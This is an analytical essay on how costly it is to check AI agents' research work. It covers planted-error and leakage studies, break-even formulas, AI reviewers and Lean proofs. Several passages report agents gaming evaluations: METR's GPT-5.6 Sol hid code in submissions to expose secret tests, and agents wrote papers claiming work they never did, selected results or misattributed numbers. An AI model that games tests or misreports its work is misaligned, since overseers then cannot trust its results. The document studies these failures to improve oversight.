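A reader can't tell from the write-up that the fine-tuning failed, because it describes the training the agent intended. Someone who reads the code might spot the mistake, but it's quicker to check the training log, which shows that the training error didn't fall as it should have. The surest test is a small new run that asks the fine-tuned model for financial advice. If the advice is still sound, the model never learned to give bad advice.

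Even repeated reading of code misses some bugs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI models audited scientific programs that human scientists' numerical tests had marked as correct or defective. Of 81 programs marked defective, 7 went undetected in all sixteen readings by two families of models in one arm of the study, and 19 in the other. Some of these may have been correct programs that faulty tests rejected. For most of the undetected programs, the written description of the problem did not fully specify what the program should do, and a reviewer reading a vague report has the same problem.

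### Test questions that leaked into the training

The test questions are supposed to be unrelated to finance, but one asks for quick ways to make money. That question is unrelated to car maintenance but very close to financial advice. If the agent generated thousands of training questions, it may be among them. The model then repeats what it learned, and the agent reports this as a broad change in behaviour. A reader could notice the overlap only if the report included both sets of questions. A simple search of the data files finds exact duplicates, but identifying near-duplicates takes judgment.

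Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for leakage in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a prompt into a finished paper. They invented a task the systems could not have seen before, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They also flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that a system had seen the answers or changed the test.

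Neither system peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in 5 of 20 runs after using only part of the data or making up its own. Three of those runs reached 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change in data. A reviewer could detect it by comparing the method section with the code, which is one of the audit checks *ScientistOne* (2026) describes.

### A grader that responds to style

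Suppose the bad financial advice is brash as well as wrong, and the model picks up the brash tone. The grader then marks brash but harmless answers as misaligned. The code computes the rate correctly, so checking it won't reveal the error. The reviewer has to read the answers, which the logs should contain. To confirm the suspicion, the reviewer can rewrite a few harmless answers in a brash tone and run the grader on them to see whether the scores change.

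Readers may be able to spot a flawed measure from the text alone if the report describes it in enough detail. In the personality paper from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the human grader called one measure weak and potentially circular. The agent's AI reviewer had already flagged that a fixed list of words might measure topic rather than verbosity.

An agent's choice of which scores to report can also depend on their order in the instructions. Luo and colleagues gave both systems two equally valid accuracy scores. When one came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it usually reported both. The choice didn't depend on which score looked better, so this was not metric gaming. Still, when the agent reported only one score, someone who read only its paper would not know that a second existed.

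### Results chosen from many unreported runs

Suppose the training has no effect, but the agent tries 20 combinations of grader, threshold and question set. If each has an independent 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent writes up the combination that showed an effect. The final code looks clean too, because it reproduces that result. The reviewer can see the selection directly only in logs of the abandoned runs. If the agent didn't keep them, the reviewer has to repeat the chosen analysis on fresh answers.

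Luo and colleagues tested how the two systems select experiments to develop or report. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, then swapped the test results so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Test data should serve only to measure the final method, so the swap should not have affected the choice. But after the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory did so 10% of the time, up from 1%.

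A write-up can hide that most of an apparent improvement comes from selecting the best results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. When the evaluator removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

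### A null result from too few answers

An agent might ask a model 24 questions once each, see no harmful answers and report that the training is safe. If the model gives harmful answers 4% of the time, the chance of seeing none is 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Even at a true rate of 12%, the agent would see none about 5% of the time. With 200 independent answers, a 4% rate would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer.

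A reader can catch this error from the text alone if it gives the sample size, but only a larger run can show whether the training did any harm. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, AI review tools detected from the drafts alone that some results depended on conditions with a single observation.

Missing information, such as a sample size, is easier to overlook than incorrect information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because a reader has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

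### A conclusion wider than the data

The agent tests one version of Qwen with one dataset and concludes that bad advice makes language models misaligned. A careful reader can compare this conclusion with the description of the experiment and see that the evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. Finding out whether the claim is true requires tests on other models and datasets.

Visible errors can still get past reviewers. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best automatic reviewer mentioned the error in only 27% of the papers. Some reviews left out errors that the reviewing system had identified in its working notes.

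### How much the code and logs help

Luo and colleagues also measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the code and logs as well as the paper. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half with the fault and half without. They planted some of the faults by hand, including every case of data leakage. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for the fault, either in the paper alone or in the paper, code and logs together.

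| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with code and logs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The model gave the right verdict 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the code and how much from the logs, and a newer model would probably do better. But the model was told which fault to look for and had the evidence, and it still missed about a fifth of the faulty projects.

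The false alarms matter even more when faults are uncommon. If 10 of 100 projects had a fault, these rates imply that the model would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound projects, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

Later studies found higher rates of error detection from papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Code caught 73% of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers when it followed a structured review. This fits the earlier result, because a planted error often contradicts the rest of the paper, while a hidden choice during the experiment leaves no such contradiction.

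Design flaws are also harder to find when the text is consistent. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made 1,858 flawed versions, typically changing only 2% of the text. When Claude Opus 5 scored a sample of 1,000 pairs one design at a time, it rated the original above the flawed version 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human validation suggests that about 86% of the planted flaws are real and make the design worse, so some of Claude's apparent errors were defensible.

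### Errors in papers that agents wrote

Planted errors show what reviewers can find, but not how often agents make such errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-up papers on unsolved problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared every paper with its code and logs, and 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had never done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that contradicted the records. The agents' instructions required their numbers to match the logs.

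The failure rate depends on the judge and on a strict rule that failed a paper for a single failed item. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed its own papers most often, 11 times out of 15. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had. Even if the true number of passes were double the original 21, more than two thirds of the papers would still fail.

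Alfaqeeh and colleagues also manually traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In the running example, the agent might report a real misbehaviour rate from another seed, or from the financial questions instead of the unrelated ones.

A reviewer who only searches the files for a reported number will usually miss that it was misattributed. Such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. In one case, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, not a result. The reviewer has to establish which run produced the number, and that requires logs they can follow. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors were more accurate with that system's detailed provenance records than with the records of two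 other research agents.

### When cheating changes the result

Cheating can make a headline number almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

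| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Part of the problem is the test suite, in which only five of 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A report that gave only one of the figures would hide a scoring decision that can change the result by a factor of more than 20. Readers would need to know how many attempts involved cheating, and someone would have to inspect the runs to find out.

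Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant metric gaming in their runs. Of the 11 coauthors who answered the question, 7 had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. In the repeat run with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

The tasks may explain the difference, since METR's tests contained hidden answers that a model could extract, while the research questions had none. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. But one honest run is weak evidence of how the model generally behaves, and Lee and colleagues found that only 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15 papers passed their integrity check. Kirgis and colleagues also defined gaming narrowly, and some of their collaborators thought settling early for a negative result came close to gaming.

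### Do agents make different errors from junior researchers?

Every error in this catalogue also occurs in human work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 published p-values (a standard measure of statistical evidence) in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Nobody has yet given junior researchers and agents the same projects and counted each group's errors, so it is not clear which group makes more.

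The main difference between agents and junior researchers is probably that a good write-up from an agent is weaker evidence of good work. A junior researcher who describes a control experiment in detail has usually run it, and one who writes clearly about a method usually understands it. An agent can write an equally detailed description of work it never did. It can also try far more variants than a person could (Mo gives the example of 10,000 configurations in one night), which increases the risk that the reported result was selected from many attempts because it looked good.

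Reviewers should therefore give little credit for polish, or even for candour. Ebadian and colleagues found that AI judges often took detail or openness as a sign of rigour. One judge preferred a flawed design partly because it disclosed that information had leaked into the training. Caveats in an agent's report deserve the same caution, because disclosing a flaw does not fix it.

It also helps to look for particular errors instead of reading for a general impression. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Code caught only 34% of the errors when it wrote a free-form review, less than half its rate with a structured one. Two of the models in Ebadian and colleagues' study also did much better when they were told that one design had a flaw and what type it was. These results come from AI reviewers, but human reviewers could plausibly benefit too.

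For the bad-advice experiment, a reviewer could first list what a sound report must contain, including the sample size, the comparison models and the number of runs the agent tried. They could then read some of the model's raw answers before the agent's summary, and trace the main misbehaviour rate back to the run that produced it. To find out whether the agent tried other graders, they should check the logs rather than ask the agent, whose explanation may not match what it did.

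## Is checking an experiment faster than redoing it?

For many puzzles, checking an answer takes less time than finding it. Splitting 8,633 into two smaller factors by hand takes a while, but anyone given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication. The factors are a short certificate, meaning evidence that settles the question on its own, so the checker doesn't need to know how the solver found them.

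A checker can reject an experiment report as soon as they find one serious bug. There is usually no single piece of evidence that shows a report is sound, because the checker has to rule out every serious flaw. Sound reports therefore take the longest to check. Suppose a checker looks for six possible flaws in random order and each takes an hour. A report with one of these flaws takes 3.5 hours to reject on average, while a sound report takes six hours to accept. Even then, the checker has ruled out only the flaws they thought of.

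A program called Lean can check a formal mathematical proof step by step. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that a proof that passes without unproved assumptions can be wrong only if Lean itself is. But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. They cite a group of agents that got 34 of 71 tasks past Lean through a shortcut in a definition. Someone still has to compare the statement with the claim, though the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. In a safety experiment, this comparison is most of the checking. A program can confirm the arithmetic, but a person has to judge whether the grader, the test questions and the comparison models measure what the agent claims.

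Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar divide across the sciences, where computers can verify proofs and code but most other ideas need slow, costly tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes this delay in an economic model, in which the cost of verifying a task is the wage multiplied by the time until feedback arrives, divided by a measure of human skill. The formula is an assumption, but it fits the running example. A software test gives feedback within minutes, whereas people might use a model for months before they learn whether its training harmed a bank's customers.

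### Five levels of checking

How long a check takes depends on how thorough it is. The table lists five levels of checking, roughly in order of how long they take a person working without agents.

| Level | In the bad-advice experiment | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Compare the conclusion with the method, sample size and comparison models | The argument makes sense, provided the report is accurate |
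| Read the code | Confirm that the scripts match the description | The agent coded the method it described |
| Reproduce | Rerun the same scripts on the same data with the same seeds | The code produces the reported numbers |
| Change one assumption | Swap the grader, the threshold or the question set | The finding doesn't depend on that choice |
| Replicate independently | Test the claim with new code, new data or both | The finding doesn't depend on whatever the checker replaced |

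Reading the write-up alone is a weak check on an experiment. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training barely helped.

Reproduction establishes more, but it needs working files. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a 2018 study in which researchers requested the underlying files for 204 *Science* papers from each paper's authors, but reproduction succeeded for only 26% of the papers. Missing files can explain many such failures, so the failures don't show that the findings were false. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* reports that most results in the social and behavioural sciences reproduce when the data and code are available. In the same project, "robustness" means that a result holds under alternative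 analyses of the same data, which is close to the fourth level.

A result can reproduce exactly and still fail with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant effect in the original pattern for 55% of the claims. Some decline was likely because they chose only positive results, but rerunning the original analyses would not have revealed that decline.

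Checking an experiment by replicating it independently by hand means redoing it, which can take as long as the original. For *PaperBench* (2025), eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning tried to replicate four papers. They overtook an early AI agent only after 24 hours, counting the time their machines ran unattended.

### The break-even rule

Suppose scoping takes s hours, checking takes c hours, and a share q of the agent's results prove sound. Each attempt costs the researcher s + c hours, and it takes 1/q attempts on average to get one sound result, so

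human hours per sound result = (s + c)/q

The agent saves time if this is less than d, the number of hours the researcher would need to do the experiment without it.

Suppose an experiment would take a researcher 40 hours by hand. If scoping takes 2 hours, checking takes 6, and half of the results are sound, the researcher spends an average of (2 + 6)/0.5 = 16 hours per sound result, so the agent saves 24 hours. If checking takes 15 hours and only 40% of the results are sound, the average rises to (2 + 15)/0.4 = 42.5 hours, and working alone would be faster.

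Rearranging the rule shows that a check saves time only if it takes less than qd − s. That limit is 18 hours in the first case and 14 in the second, so the second case's 15-hour check is one hour too long. There is also a limit to how much time a better agent can save. Even if every result were sound, a researcher who still checked each one would spend 8 hours in the first case and 17 in the second.

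The rule assumes that the researcher throws away every failed result and scopes the next attempt from scratch. If the original question was fine and only the agent's work was bad, the researcher can keep the same scope and have the agent try again. The second case then takes 2 + 15/0.4 = 39.5 hours, slightly less than working alone. The researcher could also give the agent one attempt and do the experiment by hand if it fails. That takes s + c + (1 − q)d, or 28 hours in the first case and 41 in the second.

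The basic rule also assumes, less realistically, that the researcher's own experiment is always sound and nobody has to check it. Suppose 80% of the researcher's experiments are sound and a colleague spends 15 hours checking each one. A sound result then takes (40 + 15)/0.8, or about 69 hours, well above the earlier figure of 42.5 hours. The colleague might need less time to check a person's work, but the rule would still be biased towards working by hand.

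The rule also treats all human hours as equal and ignores the cost of processors. Fifteen hours from a senior reviewer may be harder to find than 40 from a junior researcher. The comparison with d makes sense only if someone would otherwise have done the experiment. If nobody needed the answer, the agent may not have saved anyone 40 hours of work.

### When checks miss errors

Both calculations assume that the check catches every unsound result and passes every sound one. Real checks don't. Suppose half of 100 results are sound, and the check passes all of these but catches only 80% of the others. It then passes 50 sound results and 10 unsound ones, so about 83% of what passes is sound. In general, if the check catches a share k of unsound results,

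share sound after checking = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − k))

If only a fifth of the original results were sound, 56% of those that passed the same check would be sound. If half were sound but the check caught only a third of the unsound ones, 60% of those that passed would be sound. A weak check therefore adds little confidence, and even a fairly good one lets through many unsound results when the agent is usually wrong.

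Missed errors also make the agent look more efficient. In the first case, 100 attempts take 800 human hours. With a perfect check, the team accepts 50 results at 16 hours each. With the 80% check, it accepts 60 results, 10 of them unsound, so each appears to take about 13 hours.

The comparison must also include the time later lost to those errors. For every five sound results, the team accepts one unsound one. If each missed error takes L hours to discover and undo, a sound result takes 16 + 0.2L hours. This exceeds the 40 hours of working alone when L is more than 120, or three weeks of work. A wrong turn in an exploratory project might waste less time than that, but a mistaken safety assessment could waste far more and cause other harm too.

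Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants given the model and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Using the model saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

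A longer check catches more errors, but each extra hour catches fewer. In Lijo's model, each equal stretch of checking cuts the chance of missing an error by the same factor. If a 6-hour check catches 80% of unsound results, a 12-hour check would catch 96%. Excluding time lost to missed errors, the time needed per sound result in the first case rises from 16 hours to 28, so the longer check saves time overall if a missed error wastes more than 75 hours. This assumes that more time checking at the same level would eventually reveal every error, but even 12 hours spent reading a report won't reveal a failed run that the agent never mentioned.

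The model also gives an error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, but wastes 10 hours if nobody catches it. The threshold is then about 0.85% of drafts containing an error. To be 95% confident that an AI has reached that level, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. An office that produces the same report every week might collect that many, but a safety team whose experiments keep changing probably won't, so an agent's record will rarely justify skipping checks.

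### How long checking takes in practice

The best direct comparison comes from office work. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of AI on professional tasks, experts reported taking 404 minutes on average to do a task. According to monitoring software, graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's version, about 27% as long.

*GDPval* applies essentially the same rule as above to a worker who keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough. The expected time is (model time + review time)/win rate, where the win rate is how often graders preferred the model's work to an expert's. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so this approach would take more than twice as long as doing the work by hand. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and made the work 1.39 times as fast. At GPT-5's speed, a model has to win about 28% of the time to save any time.

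Newer models would probably win more often, but Lijo calculates that even a perfect model as fast as GPT-5 could make this workflow at most 3.6 times as fast, unless review also became faster. The win rate may also understate how much of the work is usable, since other experts most often rated the outputs that lost to a human's "acceptable but subpar". On the other hand, the calculation assumes that 109 minutes of review catches every error.

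Checking research can take much less time than doing it. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations, an expert needed days to grade an agent's paper on a question that had taken the expert months to answer. But the graders knew the subject unusually well, and they rejected both papers, so they could stop once they had found enough serious faults. Someone who wanted to build on the results would have had to rule out any others.

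### The agent swarms and their backlog

In Gusev and Bernal Neira's September 2026 study, agents produced papers much faster than people could review them. The researchers gave the agents an area of research, ranging from a single topic to a whole field, and told them to keep going, but gave them no scientific ideas. A fresh agent had to review every result. The researchers decided when the agents should write papers but didn't correct any of the science.

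The agents ran on a single machine, mostly using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and started thousands of subagents. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. The researchers roughly estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week.

By 25 September, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas, including optimisation and thermodynamics, and had proposed 8 programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis. Of the 45 papers, 22 were complete drafts, 9 were covered by one long summary document, and 14 existed only as notes. The researchers guessed that checking each of the 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness would take three working days, and they think this is more likely too low than too high. At that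 rate, checking everything would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months full time.

The researchers have checked only part of the work. They found no major scientific error in that part, but warn that this doesn't establish how much of the rest is sound. Lean has verified some of the proofs, though the researchers have not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts. They describe most of the work as solid research of ordinary importance, and say they based this judgment on their own reading, not on any measurement.

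Agents corrected every error the researchers know of before a person looked at the work. In one project, the agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, and a separate program had checked each certificate. A later agent found that this program accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, only 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. The audit showed that the 269 certificates had been weaker evidence than they seemed, though it did not show that any bound was false.

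By the break-even rule, the agents can save a lot of time even with a seven-month backlog. If a paper would take a researcher 400 hours and checking it takes 24, with almost no scoping, the agents save time as long as more than 6% of the papers are sound. The 400 hours are illustrative, but the conclusion would change only if a researcher could write the paper very quickly by hand. Researchers can't benefit from most of the saving yet because, with the backlog unchecked, they don't know which papers are sound.

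The result also depends on what counts as success. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which an AI system screened 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 candidate solutions that reviewers graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful. A team would check about 3 solutions for each correct one and about 15 for each meaningful one. If the 45 papers were meaningful at the same 6.5% rate, about three would be worth having, and that rate is close to the 6% at which the saving disappears.

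These numbers may not apply to safety research. The agents wrote mostly theory, which a specialist can check without running anything. An experiment may also need reruns, and no proof checker can confirm that its test questions were well chosen.

### When a second run costs almost nothing

Agents have quickly made it much cheaper to check whether a paper's results can be reproduced. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents on several tests, lists a best score of 51% on the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the reproduction test, from a run over 45 papers that cost $412. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 78% for $87, or about $2 a paper, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. After scoring some answers by hand and correcting grading errors, the maintainers declared CORE-Bench solved.

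People still had to check the test itself. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' logs with the help of an AI tool. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve through shortcuts. These problems had been hard to see while agents were too weak to reach them. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100%.

Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much time an agent saves a person who wants to reproduce a result. Five coauthors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science over 50 sessions. Half of the sessions were randomly assigned to be done by hand and half with an agent. The sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with an agent. The true difference is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of those with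 an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the person did nothing beyond starting the agent.

The study is small, the participants knew which condition they were in, and the experimenters chose papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing. The experimenters also had no independent record of the right answers, so they measured speed but not whether each reproduction was correct. The study is good evidence that agents can save time on reproduction, but not that they halve the total time needed to check an experiment. In the remaining six sessions, people stepped in partly to compare results and investigate discrepancies.

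Comparing two runs can take considerable judgment. Suppose the first run of the bad-advice experiment gives harmful answers 12% of the time and a second run, with a new seed, gives them 8% of the time. With 200 independent answers in each run, chance could easily produce that difference. With 2,000 in each, chance probably couldn't explain it, and someone has to find out what changed. There may also be no single correct standard for agreement. When Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen methods of judging whether a replication had succeeded, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

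A second run can also produce the wrong number without crashing. Of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 18 came from using the wrong metric or computation. In one, the agent calculated four accuracy scores and reported the wrong one. The agents' confidence did little to help find such errors. In repeated runs, they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence often separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

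Automated reruns can change whether an agent is worth using. In the earlier case, where each sound result takes 42.5 hours of human time, 40 of every 100 results are sound. If an agent reruns every experiment before a person looks at it, and this eliminates half of the 60 unsound results without using any human time, the researcher spends 200 hours on scoping and 1,050 on checking the remaining 70. Each sound result then takes about 31 hours, and the agent is worth using. But rerunning the same code repeats its design flaws, so eliminating half may be optimistic. A fresh agent could write new code instead, although it might make the same mistakes as the first, which the next section discusses.

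Nadgir and colleagues also point out that people who reproduce a paper by hand learn about its code and data, a benefit their timings leave out. This may not matter for a routine confirmation. But a researcher who has to explain why two runs disagree, or decide which experiment to run next, may need that knowledge and have to spend some of the saved time getting it.

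## Can AI reviewers take over the checking?

The argument for a human bottleneck depends on people doing the checking. But if one agent can run an experiment and write it up, another can presumably read the report, inspect the code and rerun the analysis, also with little human time. A team could start a reviewer for every result, so no backlog would form. Better models would improve the reviewing agents as well as the ones running experiments, so checking could keep pace with production.

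AI reviewers can take over the checking only if their approval is good evidence that a result is right. Mathematics comes closest to having such a reviewer, so it is the best place to see what people still have to do after the reviewer approves a result.

### What a proof assistant settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. It either accepts a proof or rejects it, and being persuasive doesn't help a wrong argument pass. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, this means nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

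In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents spent 88 hours producing a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

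People then had to work out what Lean had checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. But a mathematician who trusted the paper because of its Lean certificate was reading an argument that Lean had not checked.

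In a later case, Lean saved reviewers a lot of work. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. About two weeks later, five outside physicists who had checked that the Lean code matched the problem said they were satisfied. They could hardly have vouched for the proof without Lean, because they said of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

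Lean doesn't help anyone understand the proof, though. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". A proof that is correct but hard to learn from may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but someone who hoped for new tools to study turbulence still has most of the work left to do.

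Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that mathematicians were still divided in late November over the value of proofs that a computer has checked but no person has read in full. By then, specialists had certified a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but nobody had checked a new Navier–Stokes claim outside the team behind it.

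### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

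The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and the two papers that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. The withdrawn papers came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about those Lean has not verified.

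Even with a complete set of Lean proofs, people would still have to decide which results deserve attention. After OpenAI had made its own selection, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality. He found seven relevant, and Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE, the model had found solutions that others had already published. Lean would have accepted a correct formal version of any of them.

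Gusev and Bernal Neira guessed that reviewing each paper by their own agents would take three working days. At that rate, one person would need more than eight years to review the 719 remaining manuscripts. Many mathematicians can share the work, but each topic has only a few specialists. For a smaller release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff helped formalise the results and the company took responsibility for their correctness. With the October release, OpenAI warned that unformalised results might contain errors and left much of the checking to others.

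### Reviewers without a proof checker

Most safety experiments can't be translated into Lean, so an AI reviewer of an experiment is another language model that reads the material and gives an opinion. Mathematicians also use such reviewers for proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind describes a system, Aletheia, in which one component writes a proof and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a February 2026 challenge, so this kind of review can be useful even without a formal guarantee.

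A single verdict is hard to interpret, however. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts. The model called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". It may have spotted a real error, but a model that rejects every surprising claim would give the same answer about a true breakthrough. The verdict therefore means little unless we know how often the model rejects correct proofs.

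Kirgis and colleagues ran into this problem with the two agent-written papers that human experts rejected. Each agent could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the paper and a conference review form. The AI reviewers raised most of the experts' main criticisms. For example, the TabPFN agent's own reviewer pointed out, as the human expert later did, that negative results for six hand-designed statistics could not establish the paper's general conclusion.

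The reviews helped somewhat. The first reviewer gave the personality paper 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments, which the agent then ran. A later test against a rival method overturned the paper's main claim, so people reading the final version didn't have to discover that error themselves.

But the AI reviewers were poor at identifying which flaws mattered most. The human experts considered the hand-picked and artificial examples among the most damaging faults. The AI reviews listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. Roughly speaking, the agents fixed many small problems but left the most serious one in place with a caveat. A person therefore still has to do the most important part of the review, which is deciding how much each flaw matters.

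The tools also disagreed about early drafts. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended acceptance, while the other tools were much more negative. Both agents gave too much weight to the favourable review and cited it in their final reports. If agents can choose which review to emphasise, their work may end up being judged by the most lenient one.

The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad and the experts rejected them too, so the AI reviewers may have judged well, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell good judgment from blanket rejection here. A simple next step would be to give the same AI reviewers the human authors' papers on the same questions, without saying who wrote them, and see whether the scores go up.

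### How accurate are they?

In the planted-error studies described earlier, AI reviewers found anywhere from about a quarter to more than nine tenths of the errors. The better systems found a much larger share than human peer reviewers did in older trials, although those trials used different papers and errors.

Detection rates share a weakness with the Kirgis result, because a reviewer can find many flaws by objecting to everything. Ebadian and colleagues' paired designs avoid this, since a reviewer gains nothing by condemning the original and the flawed version equally. On that test Claude Opus 5 did better than guessing, but not well enough to be the only check on an important result.

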